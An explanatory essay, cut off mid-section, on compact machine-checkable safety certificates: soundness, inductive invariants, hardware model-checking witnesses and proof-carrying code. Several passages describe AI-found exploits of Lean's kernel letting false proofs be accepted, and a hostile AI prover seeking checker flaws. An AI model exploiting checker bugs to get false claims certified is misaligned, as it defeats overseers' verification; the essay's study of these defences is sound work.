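# Which AI safety properties have compact machine-checkable certificates

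## What a certificate is and when it counts as compact

In computer science, a certificate is evidence that accompanies a claim and lets a program, called the checker, confirm the claim without searching for a proof itself. The checker reads the system, the claim and the certificate, then accepts or rejects. Whatever produces the certificate is called the prover. It can be a person, an automated theorem prover or a large AI model, and nobody has to trust it. This approach is useful only when certificates stay short, and safety claims about software and AI systems vary greatly in whether they have short certificates.

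The word "certificate" can mislead because the more familiar kind, the one behind the padlock in a web browser, is a signed statement about who owns a site. Software companies sign their programs in much the same way. *Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula, 1997) argues that signatures are a weak basis for running a stranger's code, because trusted people occasionally act in bad faith, and both they and the compilers they write make mistakes. The validity of a proof certificate doesn't depend on who produced it. If somebody tampers with the program and its proof and a sound checker still accepts the pair, the altered program also has the property.

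### Search on one side, checking on the other

*A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations* (Alkassar, Böhme and colleagues, 2013) illustrates the division of labour between prover and checker with the greatest common divisor of two numbers. For 252 and 198, for example, the prover gives the answer 18 along with two more integers, 4 and −5. The checker confirms that 18 divides both numbers and that 4 × 252 − 5 × 198 = 18. This proves the answer correct, because any number that divides both 252 and 198 also divides 4 × 252 − 5 × 198, which is 18, and so cannot be larger than 18. The check does not depend on how the prover found the answer.

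The saving grows with the difficulty of the algorithm. LEDA, a widely used library of algorithms, has a routine that finds a maximum matching in a graph, meaning it pairs off as many points as possible along the graph's edges. The description and code of that routine fill 15 pages, while its checker fits on one.

A checker is sound if it never accepts a false claim, whatever certificate it receives. In the notation of Alkassar and colleagues:

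φ(x) ∧ W(x, y, w) → ψ(x, y)

If the input x is legitimate, and the test W passes on the input, the output y and the certificate w, then y is a correct output. Completeness runs the other way and belongs to the method as a whole. A complete method supplies an acceptable certificate for every true claim of its kind:

φ(x) ∧ ψ(x, y) → ∃w W(x, y, w)

An unsound checker accepts a false claim without anyone noticing, whereas an incomplete method rejects some true claims, which wastes money and frustrates users. Alkassar and colleagues prove the first formula by machine and deliberately leave the second unproved, since a user whose algorithm fails to produce a good certificate will find out when the checker rejects it.

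The certificate for 18 shows only that this one answer is correct. The same program could still get the next pair of numbers wrong. For a safety claim about a program, x is the program itself, and the certificate has to cover every possible run.

### What is left to trust

The trusted base is everything that must be correct for an accepted certificate to guarantee the intended property. It includes the checker, the semantics (the formal account of what the program's instructions do), the specification (the formal statement of the property) and the hardware. The hope is that this base is small enough for people to get right.

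A small checker can still be wrong. Kurt Mehlhorn, one of LEDA's creators and a co-author of the 2013 paper, used to tell doubters that checkers are simple programs and so can be assumed to work. When he and his colleagues later verified the checkers formally, they found that the one-page matching checker never tested whether the edges in the proposed matching were in the graph.

More serious cases come from Lean, a proof assistant in which people or AI systems write proofs and a small inner program, the kernel, checks them. Release notes of 28 July from Lean (2026) describe a kernel bug that could let a malicious program get a proof of "False" accepted, and every other statement follows from "False". *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, posted by the forum user skybrian, quotes the developers' account of how the bug surfaced. Ramana Kumar had published a "disproof", made with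 AI assistance, of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. Lean accepted the disproof even though it was worthless. The developers pushed a fix an hour after Kiran Gopinathan reported the underlying bug.

Three weeks later, Lean's August release notes listed more bugs. One was in how the kernel stored the results of earlier comparisons. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported it with help from the company's internal models, and an OpenAI agent then built two exploits. Another was outside the kernel's logic, in a counter that could overflow on machines with at least 18 GB of free memory. Old versions of the arithmetic library that Lean uses also had bugs that could produce unsound results. The trusted base had therefore always included more than the kernel's own code.

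These episodes show that soundness is a demanding requirement, because "whatever certificate it receives" includes certificates from a prover that is looking for flaws in the checker. AI systems have become good at finding such flaws, and Lean's reference manual now puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same class as malicious ones. It recommends checking proofs in this class with a tool called comparator, though the July bug got past that too. A person writes the theorem statement in a trusted file, comparator builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, and the kernel replays the proof outside the sandbox.

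The other defence is to use several checkers, since disagreements between them expose bugs that no single one would catch. A June 2026 presentation from Lean lists four independent implementations of the kernel, in three programming languages. The record so far is good but not perfect. Nanoda, a checker written in Rust, caught both of the OpenAI agent's exploits but accepted a bogus proof that used a different flaw, which it shared with the official kernel. A small checker is still a sound idea, because finding and fixing faults in a short, public program is far easier than establishing that an AI system with unknown motives has told the truth.

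Checking a proof with more kernels doesn't help if the specification is wrong. Paulson (2022), in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*, calls formulating definitions and theorem statements correctly the most important remaining concern. He considers it less pressing in mathematics, where most definitions already exist, but a major concern when someone formalises a real-world problem. For broad claims about AI behaviour, getting the specification right may well be the harder part of the work.

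### Finding, storing and checking

A certificate has three costs, and they can differ wildly for the same claim.

Finding a proof usually takes more computation than checking one. A proof is a string of symbols, so the number of candidates grows exponentially with the length allowed. Splitting the goal makes the search much smaller: if a proof of 40 binary symbols breaks into two independent halves of 20, the number of candidates falls from about 1.1 trillion to about 2 million. Even so, there is no general limit on how much computation a search may take. That computation is bearable because the prover does it only once, ahead of time, however many people later check the result. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium problems, and Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) reports that the company had fully formulated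 its results in Lean. A sceptic can rerun a checker and read the theorem statement without repeating the search.

Checking a proof is easy compared with finding one. The verifier for Metamath, a minimal proof language, is 300 lines of Python and runs in time proportional to the length of the proof. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) emphasize this contrast in *Provably safe systems*.

Storage has also shaped the field, though it gets less attention. In 1972 Robin Milner's proof assistant Stanford LCF kept whole proofs in memory, and they filled it, because the machine could address little more than 1 MB. Milner designed the successor system to discard each proof step after performing it and keep only the theorem. The programming language's type system guaranteed that only valid inferences could create a theorem. Paulson, whose own prover Isabelle follows this design, thinks its critics fuss too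 much about stored proofs, but he acknowledges that the system produces nothing an outsider could check independently. The alternative, known as the de Bruijn criterion, is to store the low-level proof in full so that anyone can write a small checker for it. This takes more storage, but it is necessary when the prover and user do not trust each other.

The length of a certificate also depends on the checker. *A self-verifying theorem prover* describes a series of eleven checkers. Level 1 accepts only the most primitive steps and is simple enough for people to validate by reading it. Each higher level accepts new kinds of step, so its proofs are more concise and can take less time to build and check, but the checker itself is more complicated to verify. Lean offers a cruder version of this trade-off. It can run a calculation as compiled code and trust the result, which may save the kernel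 a great deal of work, but the compiler then joins the trusted base and external checkers cannot check the proof. Necula's later textbook chapter, also called *Proof-Carrying Code*, notes that minimizing the verifier puts almost the entire burden of detailed proof on whoever produces the code.

A checker that did the whole search itself would need no certificate, so a useful definition has to bound the checking time as well as the certificate's length. A certificate is compact if both are polynomial in the size of the system and the claim, meaning they grow no faster than some fixed power of that size, rather than doubling with every added bit. Practical standards are stricter. *A proof system for graph (non)-isomorphism verification* (2021) cites advice from McConnell and colleagues that checking time should preferably be linear in the combined size of the input, output and certificate.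 The paper's own checker narrowly misses linear time because some of its rules require a pass over the table of the graph's edges.

### A circuit with 40 input bits

Suppose a circuit reads 40 bits and has one output wire, which switches on whenever the circuit does something harmful. To show that a harmful input exists, the prover writes one down. That 40-bit input is the certificate, and the checker verifies it by evaluating the circuit once.

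Showing by brute force that no harmful input exists requires trying all 2^40 inputs, about 1.1 trillion, which takes about 13 days at a million evaluations per second. A log of the results would not help, because a checker that doesn't trust the log has to redo every evaluation. With 80-bit inputs, the certificate that a harmful input exists grows to 80 bits, while the brute-force search to show that none exists would take about 38 billion years at the same rate.

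In complexity theory, NP is the class of yes-or-no questions whose "yes" answers have compact certificates, and coNP is the class whose "no" answers do. "Does some input switch the wire on?" is in NP because an input that switches it on is a compact certificate for "yes". The same input would justify a "no" to "Does every input leave the wire off?", so that question is in coNP. A safety engineer wants a compact certificate that every input leaves the wire off, but membership in coNP does not guarantee one. Whether such certificates always exist is an open problem, and most complexity theorists expect that they do not.

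Negative claims can also have short proofs. Alkassar and colleagues discuss a program that decides whether a graph is connected, meaning that a path runs between every two of its points. If the graph is connected, a spanning tree (a selection of edges that links all the points without loops) proves it. If it is not, some pair of points has no path between them, and checking this directly could mean ruling out an astronomical number of candidate routes. The prover can instead mark some of the points, at least one but not all, and the checker goes through the edges once to confirm that none joins a marked point to an unmarked one. Any path from a marked point to an unmarked one would have to include such an edge, so no such path exists. Every useful certificate for a universal claim similarly replaces enumeration with a reason why the claim holds.

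### Certifying one system is easier than deciding for all

A procedure that decides a property has to give the right answer for every system, including systems designed to defeat it. For circuits, the known general methods take exponential time in the worst case, and for programs with unlimited memory, no procedure can decide every such question. These results, often cited to argue that verifying AI is hopeless, bear less directly on certification than they seem to, because a certificate only has to exist for one system, and that system's builder may be willing to help.

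In the 40-bit example, the builder could add a last gate that lets the harmful signal through only if the first input bit is both 0 and 1. That can never happen, so a one-line certificate identifying the gate proves the wire stays off, however complex the rest of the circuit is. Real designs use more useful gates, such as a filter that compares each outgoing command with a short list of permitted ones. In both cases, the builder shapes the system so that its safety has a short proof.

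Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, turned this into an engineering scheme. An operating system publishes its safety policy, and anyone who wants to run code inside it must supply the code with a proof that it complies, so the operating system does not have to work out whether arbitrary code is safe. If a safe program lacks a proof, the supplier is best placed to fix this and must either find a proof or rewrite the program. The scheme assumes that the builder understands the system well enough to say why it is safe, which is a strong assumption for a large neural network.

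### Safety, liveness and two-run properties

What a certificate must contain depends on the form of the claim, and three forms cover most of what people ask of software.

A safety property is a claim that something bad never happens, such as "This photo app never deletes a picture unless the user has pressed delete." If the claim is false, a finite record of one run, up to the moment the picture disappears, is enough to show this. This meaning is narrower than the everyday sense of "AI safety", which covers almost anything that could go wrong.

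A liveness property is a claim that something good eventually happens, for instance that every document sent to the printer gets printed. No finite wait can refute it, because a missing document might still print later. Adding a deadline turns the claim into a safety property. If a document still hasn't printed after ten minutes, the claim "every document prints within ten minutes" is false.

A two-run property compares two runs of a system. For example, many login pages are supposed to give the same reply to a wrong password whether or not the account exists, so that a stranger cannot find out who has one. A single failed login cannot show whether the page does this. Showing that it doesn't takes two attempts, one with a real account name and one with an invented name, that get different replies. Two-run properties are a simple case of what computer scientists call hyperproperties, which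 are claims about sets of runs, and many claims about secrecy take this form.

### The proposal to make AI systems prove their own safety

Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Omohundro, a computer scientist, want to apply the division between prover and checker to advanced AI. AI systems would discover algorithms, write them as conventional code and prove that the code meets its specification. People would control the specification, with AI assistance, and the AI would not be allowed to write the checker. Hardware would refuse to run code without a valid proof. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that the deployed systems generally won't be neural networks, which they think are too messy inside to verify easily. They hope other AI tools will extract what a network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary software. The scheme is attractive because it doesn't depend on the prover's motives. Even a hostile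 superintelligence cannot prove a false theorem if the checker is sound, a condition that needs stating after the summer of 2026.

They support the plan with Gödel's completeness theorem, which states that whatever holds in all models of a theory has a proof. They reason that because computers have finitely many states, if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, and a capable enough adversary may find it. This inference is fair for a finite system, since any true claim can be proved by checking every case. But the theorem doesn't limit the length of the proof. The 40-bit circuit can be proved harmless by checking 1.1 trillion cases, but if nobody has found a shorter argument, the only known proof for the 80-bit version is too long for anyone to store or check. A system can therefore be safe and still have no certificate that its builder could hand over, and a rule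 that admits only certified systems would exclude it.

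## Inductive invariants for safety properties

The 40-bit circuit reads one input and stops, so it has a fixed number of cases. Most software keeps running, and its safety properties have to hold however long it runs. The usual certificate is an inductive invariant, a condition that holds at the start, is preserved by every step and excludes every bad state. Given an invariant, a checker can verify runs of any length by examining single steps.

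### Why single steps are enough

A state is the value of all the system's variables at one moment. Write Init(x) for "x is a possible starting state", T(x, x′) for "one step can lead from x to x′" and Bad(x) for "the safety property forbids x". If the next state depends on an outside input, T allows several values of x′ for the same x. A condition I is an inductive invariant if three formulas hold for all states x and x′:

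Init(x) → I(x)

I(x) ∧ T(x, x′) → I(x′)

I(x) → ¬Bad(x)

We call these the start, step and exclusion conditions. For any run x₀, x₁, …, xₙ, the start condition gives I(x₀), and applying the step condition repeatedly gives I(x₁) through I(xₙ). By the exclusion condition, none of these states is bad. This argument holds for every n, so the amount of checking does not grow with the length of the run.

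The step condition has to hold for every state that satisfies I, including states that no run ever reaches, so a safety property can be true and still fail this condition.

### An agent with a budget

Suppose an AI agent may spend at most 100 units of money. A small ledger program stores the amount spent, s, and the amount reserved, r, as whole numbers that both start at 0. The agent may reserve a further amount k ≥ 0 if s + r + k ≤ 100, and the ledger then adds k to r. When the agent commits, the ledger adds r to s and resets r to 0.

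The property to certify, s ≤ 100, is true but not inductive. The state s = 100, r = 50 satisfies it, and a commit from that state leads to s = 150. The ledger never reaches that state, but a checker that examines one step in isolation cannot rule it out. Such a step is a counterexample to induction. It shows that the proposed condition is too weak, not that the system is unsafe.

A stronger condition repairs the proof:

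s ≥ 0, r ≥ 0 and s + r ≤ 100

The invariant holds at the start, where both numbers are 0. A reservation keeps the sum within 100 because the ledger checks this before allowing it. A commit moves money from r to s and leaves the sum unchanged. Neither operation can make s or r negative. Since r ≥ 0, it follows that s ≤ s + r ≤ 100. Without the requirement that r ≥ 0, s could be 150 with r = −50, and the sum would still be 100.

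This one line covers 5,151 reachable states, because r can take 101 values when s is 0, 100 when s is 1, and so on down to a single value when s is 100. With a budget of a million, the ledger would have about 500 billion reachable states, but the line would be only four digits longer.

If the programmer forgot the reserved money and tested only s + k ≤ 100, then with s = 0 and r = 60 the agent could reserve another 60, raising s + r to 120. The step condition fails at that reservation, even though the overspending happens only at the next commit.

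The proof doesn't depend on how the agent chooses k, so the certificate would be just as short if a neural network made the choices. The certificate covers only money that passes through the ledger, and it doesn't show that the agent ever buys anything, since claims of that kind need a ranking function. For systems that move continuously, such as a robot arm, engineers use barrier functions, which are closely related to inductive invariants.

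### Looking back more than one step

A checker that considers two steps at a time can accept the original property, s ≤ 100, without strengthening it. When two consecutive states both satisfy the property, the step between them was either a reservation, in which case the ledger's test guarantees s + r ≤ 100 in the later state, or a commit, which leaves r at 0. In both cases, a commit from the later state cannot push s above 100. The state s = 100, r = 50 is no longer a counterexample because no step leads into it.

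This method, called k-induction, requires the property to hold in the first k states of every run and any k consecutive good states to lead to another good one. It can shorten the invariant, but the formula to check contains k copies of T, and some systems need a very large k. *Stratified Certification for k-Induction* (Yu, Froleyks and colleagues, 2022) translates the result back into an ordinary invariant of a larger circuit. One can picture this circuit as storing the previous state next to the current one, so that "the last two states were both good" becomes a condition on one bigger state. The checker then needs no special rule for k and can also be used for other proof methods.

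### When no invariant is short

Every safe system with finitely many states has an inductive invariant, namely the set of its reachable states. That set contains the starting states, no step leads out of it, and it contains no bad states. For the ledger, this set can be described in one line, but in general it may be an enormous list with no usable pattern.

A prover can look for whichever inductive invariant is easiest to describe. The invariant must include every reachable state and exclude every state from which some run leads to a bad one, but it can include or exclude other states as long as the step condition holds. For example, the ledger has a second invariant, "s ≤ 100 and s + r ≤ 100", which also admits states with negative reservations. These states never occur, so including them does no harm.

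Sometimes a system has only one inductive invariant that proves it safe. Suppose 40 lamps are all off at first, each step flips any two of them, and the bad state is the one in which only the first lamp is on. The number of lit lamps stays even, so the system is safe. The invariant must include every state with an even number of lit lamps, because all of them are reachable, and exclude every state with an odd number, because each can lead to the bad state. The only such invariant is therefore "an even number of lamps is lit".

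Whether the invariant "an even number of the 40 lamps are on" counts as short depends on the language of the certificate. A circuit can test it with 39 exclusive-or gates. Many tools instead write invariants as a list of clauses, each of which requires at least one of the lamps it mentions to be in a specified state, on or off. A clause that leaves out any lamp would exclude a state with an even number of lamps on as well as one with an odd number, so every clause has to mention all 40 lamps and can exclude only one odd state. The list would need 2^39 clauses, about 550 billion.

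*Complexity and Information in Invariant Inference* (Feldman, Immerman and colleagues, 2020) proves that deciding whether a short inductive invariant exists is Σ2-complete, where "short" means that the number of clauses is at most a fixed polynomial in the number of variables. The class Σ2 contains questions of the form "Is there some y such that every x passes a quick test?", such as "Do I have a move that leaves my opponent without a good reply?" A Σ2-complete question is as hard as any in Σ2, and most theorists believe that Σ2 contains questions harder than anything in NP or coNP.

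The two layers are easy to see in the case of invariants. There must be some short condition I, and every single step must preserve it. To show that the problem is as hard as any other in the class, Feldman and colleagues turn an arbitrary two-layer question into a system. Given a test on two k-bit strings y and x, the system goes through the values of y in order and, for each one, tries every x. It has three flags:

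- a goes on when some x fails the test for the current y.
- b stays on until the system finds a y for which every x passes.
- e, the error flag, goes on at the end of the sweep if b is still on.

The system is safe exactly when a good y exists. If v is the first good one, this is an inductive invariant:

¬e ∧ (b → y ≤ v) ∧ ((b ∧ a) → y < v)

In words, the invariant is that there is no error, the search has not gone past v while b is on, and a y that has already failed comes before v. With k = 40, the full sweep takes 2^80 steps, but the invariant needs at most 81 clauses. However, the prover must know v to write the invariant down, and finding v means answering the original two-layer question.

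Some safe systems very probably have no small invariant, whether written as a list of clauses or in any of the other usual languages. If every safe system had an invariant that fitted in a small circuit, deciding whether a system is safe would be a Σ2 problem. But this problem is complete for PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time, and few theorists expect Σ2 and PSPACE to be equal.

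### Searching for the invariant

Automatic tools often begin with the target property and strengthen it whenever they find a counterexample to induction. For the ledger, a tool might find s = 100, r = 50 and exclude that state. If it excludes nothing else, it will next find s = 100, r = 51, and so on. To finish in reasonable time, it has to generalise from one counterexample to a condition such as s + r ≤ 100. If it generalises too far, it will exclude a state that the ledger can reach.

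Feldman and colleagues prove a limit on how well this can work. Their result applies to tools that get information about the system only through queries about whether every step from a state satisfying one condition ends in a state satisfying another. IC3, a leading method in hardware verification, works this way. For the sweeping system with k = 40, any such tool needs at least 2^40 queries in the worst case, even with unlimited computation between them.

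The limit doesn't apply to a builder who already knows why the design is safe. Restricted forms of invariant are also much easier to find. If the invariant is a plain conjunction of single facts, the Houdini algorithm needs only a polynomial number of calls to a SAT solver, a program that looks for values that make a logical formula true. Feldman and colleagues describe a family of counters that grow only by even amounts. For these counters, excluding dangerous states one by one takes exponentially many queries, but a simplified version of IC3 finds an invariant of n clauses in n² queries.

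### The invariant needs a proof of its own

The recipient of an invariant must still check the three conditions. For the ledger, this takes a few lines of algebra. For a circuit with thousands of gates, the step condition is a claim about every possible pair of states. Deciding such a claim in propositional logic is a coNP problem, so the condition may have no short proof.

In the sweeping system, once the invariant specifies v, the checker must still confirm that all 2^40 values of x pass the test for v, which is the same problem as the 40-bit circuit. An invariant can remove the difficulty of checking long runs but leave a single step that is too hard to check, so an invariant alone doesn't meet the definition of a compact certificate.

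A full certificate includes a proof of each condition as well. For the step condition, the prover shows that no values satisfy

I(x) ∧ T(x, x′) ∧ ¬I(x′)

SAT solvers can record such proofs in standard formats such as DRAT and LRAT. The proof is a list of clauses, each justified by earlier ones, that ends in a contradiction. LRAT also records which earlier clauses justify each new one, so the checker doesn't have to search for them. Checking takes polynomial time in the length of the proof, but the proof may be exponentially long.

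AI agents can now write the checkers for these proofs. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) describes how agents built both an LRAT checker and a machine-checked proof that any formula whose proof the checker accepts has no solution. In tests with deliberately damaged versions, one that swapped the commands for reporting success and failure still passed formal verification, even though it printed "verified" every time it rejected a proof. The repaired design extends the formal proof to the function that prints the verdict.

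A prover can also show that a system is safe for a fixed number of steps, without using an invariant. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (2026) gives language-model agents this task for eight safe circuits. The formula joins H copies of the step relation end to end and is satisfiable exactly when the circuit can reach a bad state within H steps. The agent must submit a DRAT proof that the formula is unsatisfiable. An accepted proof shows only that the circuit is safe for the first H steps. Covering more steps requires a larger formula, whereas an invariant would cover every H at once.

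### Certificates for hardware

Chip designers have the most experience with these certificates. A hardware model checker takes a safety property and a circuit with memory, then looks for a run that breaks the property or a proof that no such run exists. Since 2024, the field's main competition has required evidence for both answers in its basic safety track, where models are circuits of individual gates. The evidence for an unsafe circuit is a run that anyone can replay, and for a safe one it is a second circuit, called the witness circuit, that comes with an inductive property.

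The certificate is a circuit rather than a bare formula because model checkers often simplify or rearrange a design before proving anything about it, so the invariant they find may not fit the original. Froleyks, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing Certificates to the Hardware Model Checking Competition*, describe the five formulas that a checker called Certifaiger tests:

- Reset and Transition make sure that the witness circuit can follow every run of the original.
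- Property makes sure that whenever the witness circuit's property holds, so does the original one.
- Base and Step are the start and step conditions for the witness circuit's property.

If the original circuit had a run ending in a bad state, the witness circuit could have a matching run ending in a state that violates the witness circuit's own property, which Base and Step rule out. Certifaiger also quickly checks that the rules for setting the initial memory have no circular dependencies.

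Most of these certificates are small. In the 2024 competition, the geometric mean size of the witness circuits was 1.74 times the original's gate count, and more than 80% were less than twice the original's size. Some were smaller than the original, because a witness may omit parts of the design that don't affect the property. One model checker, however, produced a witness with over 7 million gates for a circuit with fewer than 2,000.

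The winner, rIC3, solved 248 of the 319 problems, and checking all its evidence added only 34% to its running time. Froleyks and colleagues also compared rIC3 with ABC, the 2020 winner, which produces no certificates. With a limit of one hour per problem, rIC3 solved 242 of the 2024 problems, including checking, and ABC solved 227. ABC's version was four years older, so this doesn't prove that certificates add no overhead, but a tool can evidently produce them and still be the best available.

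Witness size was a poor guide to checking time. Certifaiger checked the 7-million-gate witness in under 15 minutes, less time than the model checker had taken to find it. Two of the hardest witnesses to check were 20% smaller than the circuits they certified. In six cases, solving and checking together took well over the one-hour limit for solving, but for five of those circuits another model checker had found a witness that took under 100 seconds to check. There is therefore good reason to look for an invariant that is quick to check as well as short.

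These checks are fast partly because SAT solvers are good. The competition's certificates contain no proofs of the five formulas, so Certifaiger passes the formulas to a solver called Kissat, which has to solve them from scratch. In *Challenging Certificates from Model Checking*, Froleyks, Yu and Biere (2025) ran an older solver, MiniSat, on 20 of the harder formulas, and it failed to finish 11 of them in ten hours. One of the 11 came from a circuit that rIC3 had proved safe in 0.64 seconds. Kissat checked every valid certificate from the competition within the same ten-hour limit. By the standard of the previous section, these witness circuits are compact in length, but their checking time has no guaranteed bound.

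The requirement has exposed mistakes. Before the 2024 competition, the organisers tested the entrants on random circuits, and every model checker produced some invalid certificates. In the competition, 44 of 1,536 certificates were invalid, including eight supposed counterexamples for circuits that other model checkers had proved safe.

The 2025 results are similar. Preiner, Froleyks and Biere (2025), in *Hardware Model Checking Competition 2025 (13th Edition)*, report 992 certificates for safe circuits, of which 9 were wrong. All 175 of rIC3's "safe" answers passed. Checking the evidence for the gate-level tracks took 33 hours, compared with 900 hours of solving. This ratio makes checking look faster than it is, because the 900 hours include many runs that hit the time limit without an answer, but the checker also had far fewer processor cores, which has the opposite effect. In these tracks,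 86 of the 594 problems went unsolved, so the figures for certificate size exclude those circuits.

Trusting an accepted certificate still requires trusting Certifaiger and Kissat, neither of which comes with a machine-checked proof in this setting. *Certifying Phase Abstraction* (Froleyks, Yu and colleagues, 2024) argues that certificates need to be simple enough for a fully verified checker, and the competition's organisers name such a checker as a goal. Attaching LRAT proofs would remove Kissat from the trusted base but make certificates longer.

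Practice is less settled outside the gate-level safety track. In 2025 the organisers did not yet require certificates for safe designs in the tracks that describe circuits with whole numbers and memory arrays. *Hardware Model Checking Competition 2025* (Biere, Froleyks and Preiner, 2025) lists certificates as optional for liveness properties that hold. Hardware tools can also check C programs that have been translated into circuits, but the translator in *Circuit-Based Program Verification* (2026) carries only counterexamples back to the program, and the paper leaves proofs of correctness for later work.

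Requiring a certificate also limits which simplifications a tool can use. Designers often need to show that an optimised circuit behaves like the one it replaces, which they can state as the safety property that the two circuits' outputs never differ. Seufert and Scholl (2026), in *Certified Sequential Sweep Without Unrolling*, prove this property with IC3. IC3's proofs are already inductive invariants, so Certifaiger can check them with acceptable extra time and memory. When their tool first moves memory elements to simplify the problem, it has to translate the invariant back to the original circuits. ABC's specialised tool for the same job, dprove, applies many simplifications in sequence and emits no certificate. Seufert and Scholl doubt that current techniques could feasibly produce one for its whole workflow.

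## Proof-carrying code for type and memory safety

The witness circuits in the hardware competition were mostly small, but checking them meant giving a solver five large formulas. The formulas for memory safety, the claim that a program reads and writes only the memory it may use, usually break into small pieces. Only instructions that read or write memory can access a forbidden address, so the claim amounts to one local condition for each such instruction. Type safety, the claim that a program never misuses a value (for instance by treating a number as an address), splits up in the same way. The proof then only has to carry a few facts from one instruction to the next, mostly about the registers, the few slots where a processor holds the values it is working on.

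Necula and Lee's 1996 scheme for kernel extensions, which they named proof-carrying code, relies on this.

### From a program to a condition

The policy in Necula and Lee's scheme has three parts: a precondition stating what the kernel guarantees when it calls the supplied code, a set of proof rules, and a procedure that turns any program into a logical formula called the verification condition. If the formula is true, the program is safe.

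The procedure starts at the last instruction and works backwards. Write VC(i) for what must hold just before instruction i if the rest of the program is to run safely:

- If instruction i puts b + n into register d, VC(i) is VC(i + 1) with b + n substituted for d.
- If it loads a word from address b + n, VC(i) also requires readable(b + n).
- If it stores a word at address b + n, VC(i) also requires writable(b + n).
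- If it jumps when b = 0, VC(i) requires the condition at the jump's target when b = 0 and VC(i + 1) when b ≠ 0.

One of Necula and Lee's examples is a kernel table with an entry for each user process. An entry consists of a tag and a data word, each 8 bytes long. A process may install code in the kernel that reads both words of its entry, but the code may change the data word only if the tag is not zero. When the kernel calls this code, register r0 contains the address of the tag, written a below. The precondition is

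readable(a) ∧ readable(a + 8) ∧ (tag ≠ 0 → writable(a + 8))

The sample program adds 1 to the data word when the policy permits it:

1. Put r0 + 8 into r1.
2. Load the word at r0 + 8 into r0.
3. Load the word at r1 − 8 into r2.
4. Add 1 to r0.
5. If r2 = 0, jump to instruction 7.
6. Store r0 at address r1.
7. Return.

Its verification condition is

readable(a + 8) ∧ readable(a + 8 − 8) ∧ (tag ≠ 0 → writable(a + 8))

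The three parts come from instructions 2, 3 and 6. They nearly repeat the precondition, and the proof only has to add that a + 8 − 8 = a. Because 64-bit sums wrap around at 2^64, the proof rule for this equation also requires a to lie between 0 and 2^64 − 1, which the full precondition includes.

The kernel computes the verification condition from the code it received, so a supplier cannot substitute a formula that is easier to prove. The kernel then checks the proof with about five pages of C code. The program and its proof fit in 340 bytes, and checking the proof took 1.4 milliseconds on a 1990s workstation.

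Necula and Lee tested proof-carrying code mainly on packet filters, small programs that decide which network packets an application receives. The filters could read the packet and a 16-byte scratch area but write only to the scratch area.

| What the filter accepts | Instructions | Code and proof (bytes) | Checking time (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All IP packets | 8 | 385 | 0.78 |
| IP packets from one network | 15 | 516 | 1.07 |
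| TCP packets for one port | 28 | 814 | 1.71 |
| IP or ARP packets between two networks | 47 | 1,024 | 2.35 |

The longest filter has almost six times as many instructions as the shortest, but its binary is less than three times as large. Finding a proof took 5 to 10 seconds, thousands of times longer than checking it. The certified filters ran about ten times faster than filters in the standard system, which interpreted each instruction and checked memory accesses at run time. The TCP filter saved enough time to make up for the time spent checking its proof after 1,200 packets, which took little more than a second to arrive on the authors' network.

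A supplier who cannot prove that a memory access is safe can add a test to the program just before it. The proof can then assume the tested condition on the branch where the test passes, though the added test makes the program slightly slower.

### Loops and repeated branches

The packet filters only jump forwards, so a single backward pass covers every path. A loop needs an inductive invariant, attached to the point where each iteration begins. Necula and Lee tested a 39-instruction checksum routine with an 8-instruction loop, and wrote the invariant by hand because their prover could not find it. The binary was 1,610 bytes and took 3.6 milliseconds to check.

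Invariants also keep proofs short in programs without loops. A branch puts two copies of whatever follows it into the verification condition, one for each outcome. If the two paths rejoin and another branch follows, the copies double again, so 20 branches in a row can produce about a million copies of the final condition. An invariant at each point where the paths rejoin stops the doubling, because the checker then treats each stretch between invariants as a separate small program. The 20 branches become 20 stretches with two outcomes each. Necula and Lee had not seen the exponential growth in practice, but they recommended adding invariants to control it.

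### Types as the certificate

Compilers for typed languages already have many of the invariants that a proof needs. In Necula's example, a function adds up the numbers in a list, and its loop invariant is that one register holds a list of the right type and another holds an integer. In general, the invariant for type safety gives the type of every register whose value the program may still use.

These types also describe memory. If a register holds a non-empty list, the rules imply that it contains a readable address where the first element is stored, and that the next word is also readable and holds the rest of the list. So when the program tests whether the list is empty, the next two loads are safe on the "not empty" branch. After those loads, the register for the remaining list again holds a list, which restores the invariant.

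In typed assembly language, the types are the whole certificate. The compiler annotates each jump target with the types of the registers at that point. The checker starts from each annotation and updates the types after each instruction. At each jump, it compares the current types with the annotation at the target. It needs no separate proof because it can apply the typing rules without searching. The annotations grow with the number of jump targets and registers in use, and the checker can verify them in one pass over the code.

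A type system can express only a fixed set of properties. Necula's textbook chapter presents proof-carrying code as the more adaptable framework for properties beyond type safety. One of the rival packet filters in the 1996 experiments was written in Modula-3, a type-safe language whose type system could not express that every packet is at least 64 bytes long. The compiler therefore kept bounds checks in the compiled program that a proof would have made unnecessary.

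Neither kind of certificate shows that the program works as intended. The list function would still be type-safe if it returned 0 for every list, and a memory-safe packet filter can discard the wrong packets.

The recipient also has to trust the procedure that computes the verification condition, where a mistake would be just as serious as one in the five-page checker. *A Trustworthy Proof Checker* gives the size of the trusted base for complete systems. Java virtual machines, which check types before running a program, had trusted bases of 50,000 to 200,000 lines. A system called SpecialJ used proof-carrying code to reduce this to 36,000, and the paper's own design needs fewer than 2,700.

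### Linux and the 800-byte buffer

Linux has the same problem on a much larger scale. Since December 2014 its kernel has included eBPF, a system that lets users load small programs into a running kernel to process network traffic, monitor the machine or enforce security rules. *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* (Gbadamosi, Leonardi and colleagues, 2024) describes how a component called the verifier inspects every program before the kernel runs it. These programs normally arrive without a proof of safety, so the verifier has to analyze the code to establish that each one is safe.

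To do this quickly, the verifier tracks a range of possible values for each register separately. It therefore loses any relation between two registers and rejects some safe programs. *Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026), a Rutgers University report from November, describes one such program, which writes two stack traces (records of which functions are running) one after the other into an 800-byte buffer. The first write returns its length, n, which is at most 800. The second starts at position n and may write at most 800 − n bytes, so it cannot go past byte 800.

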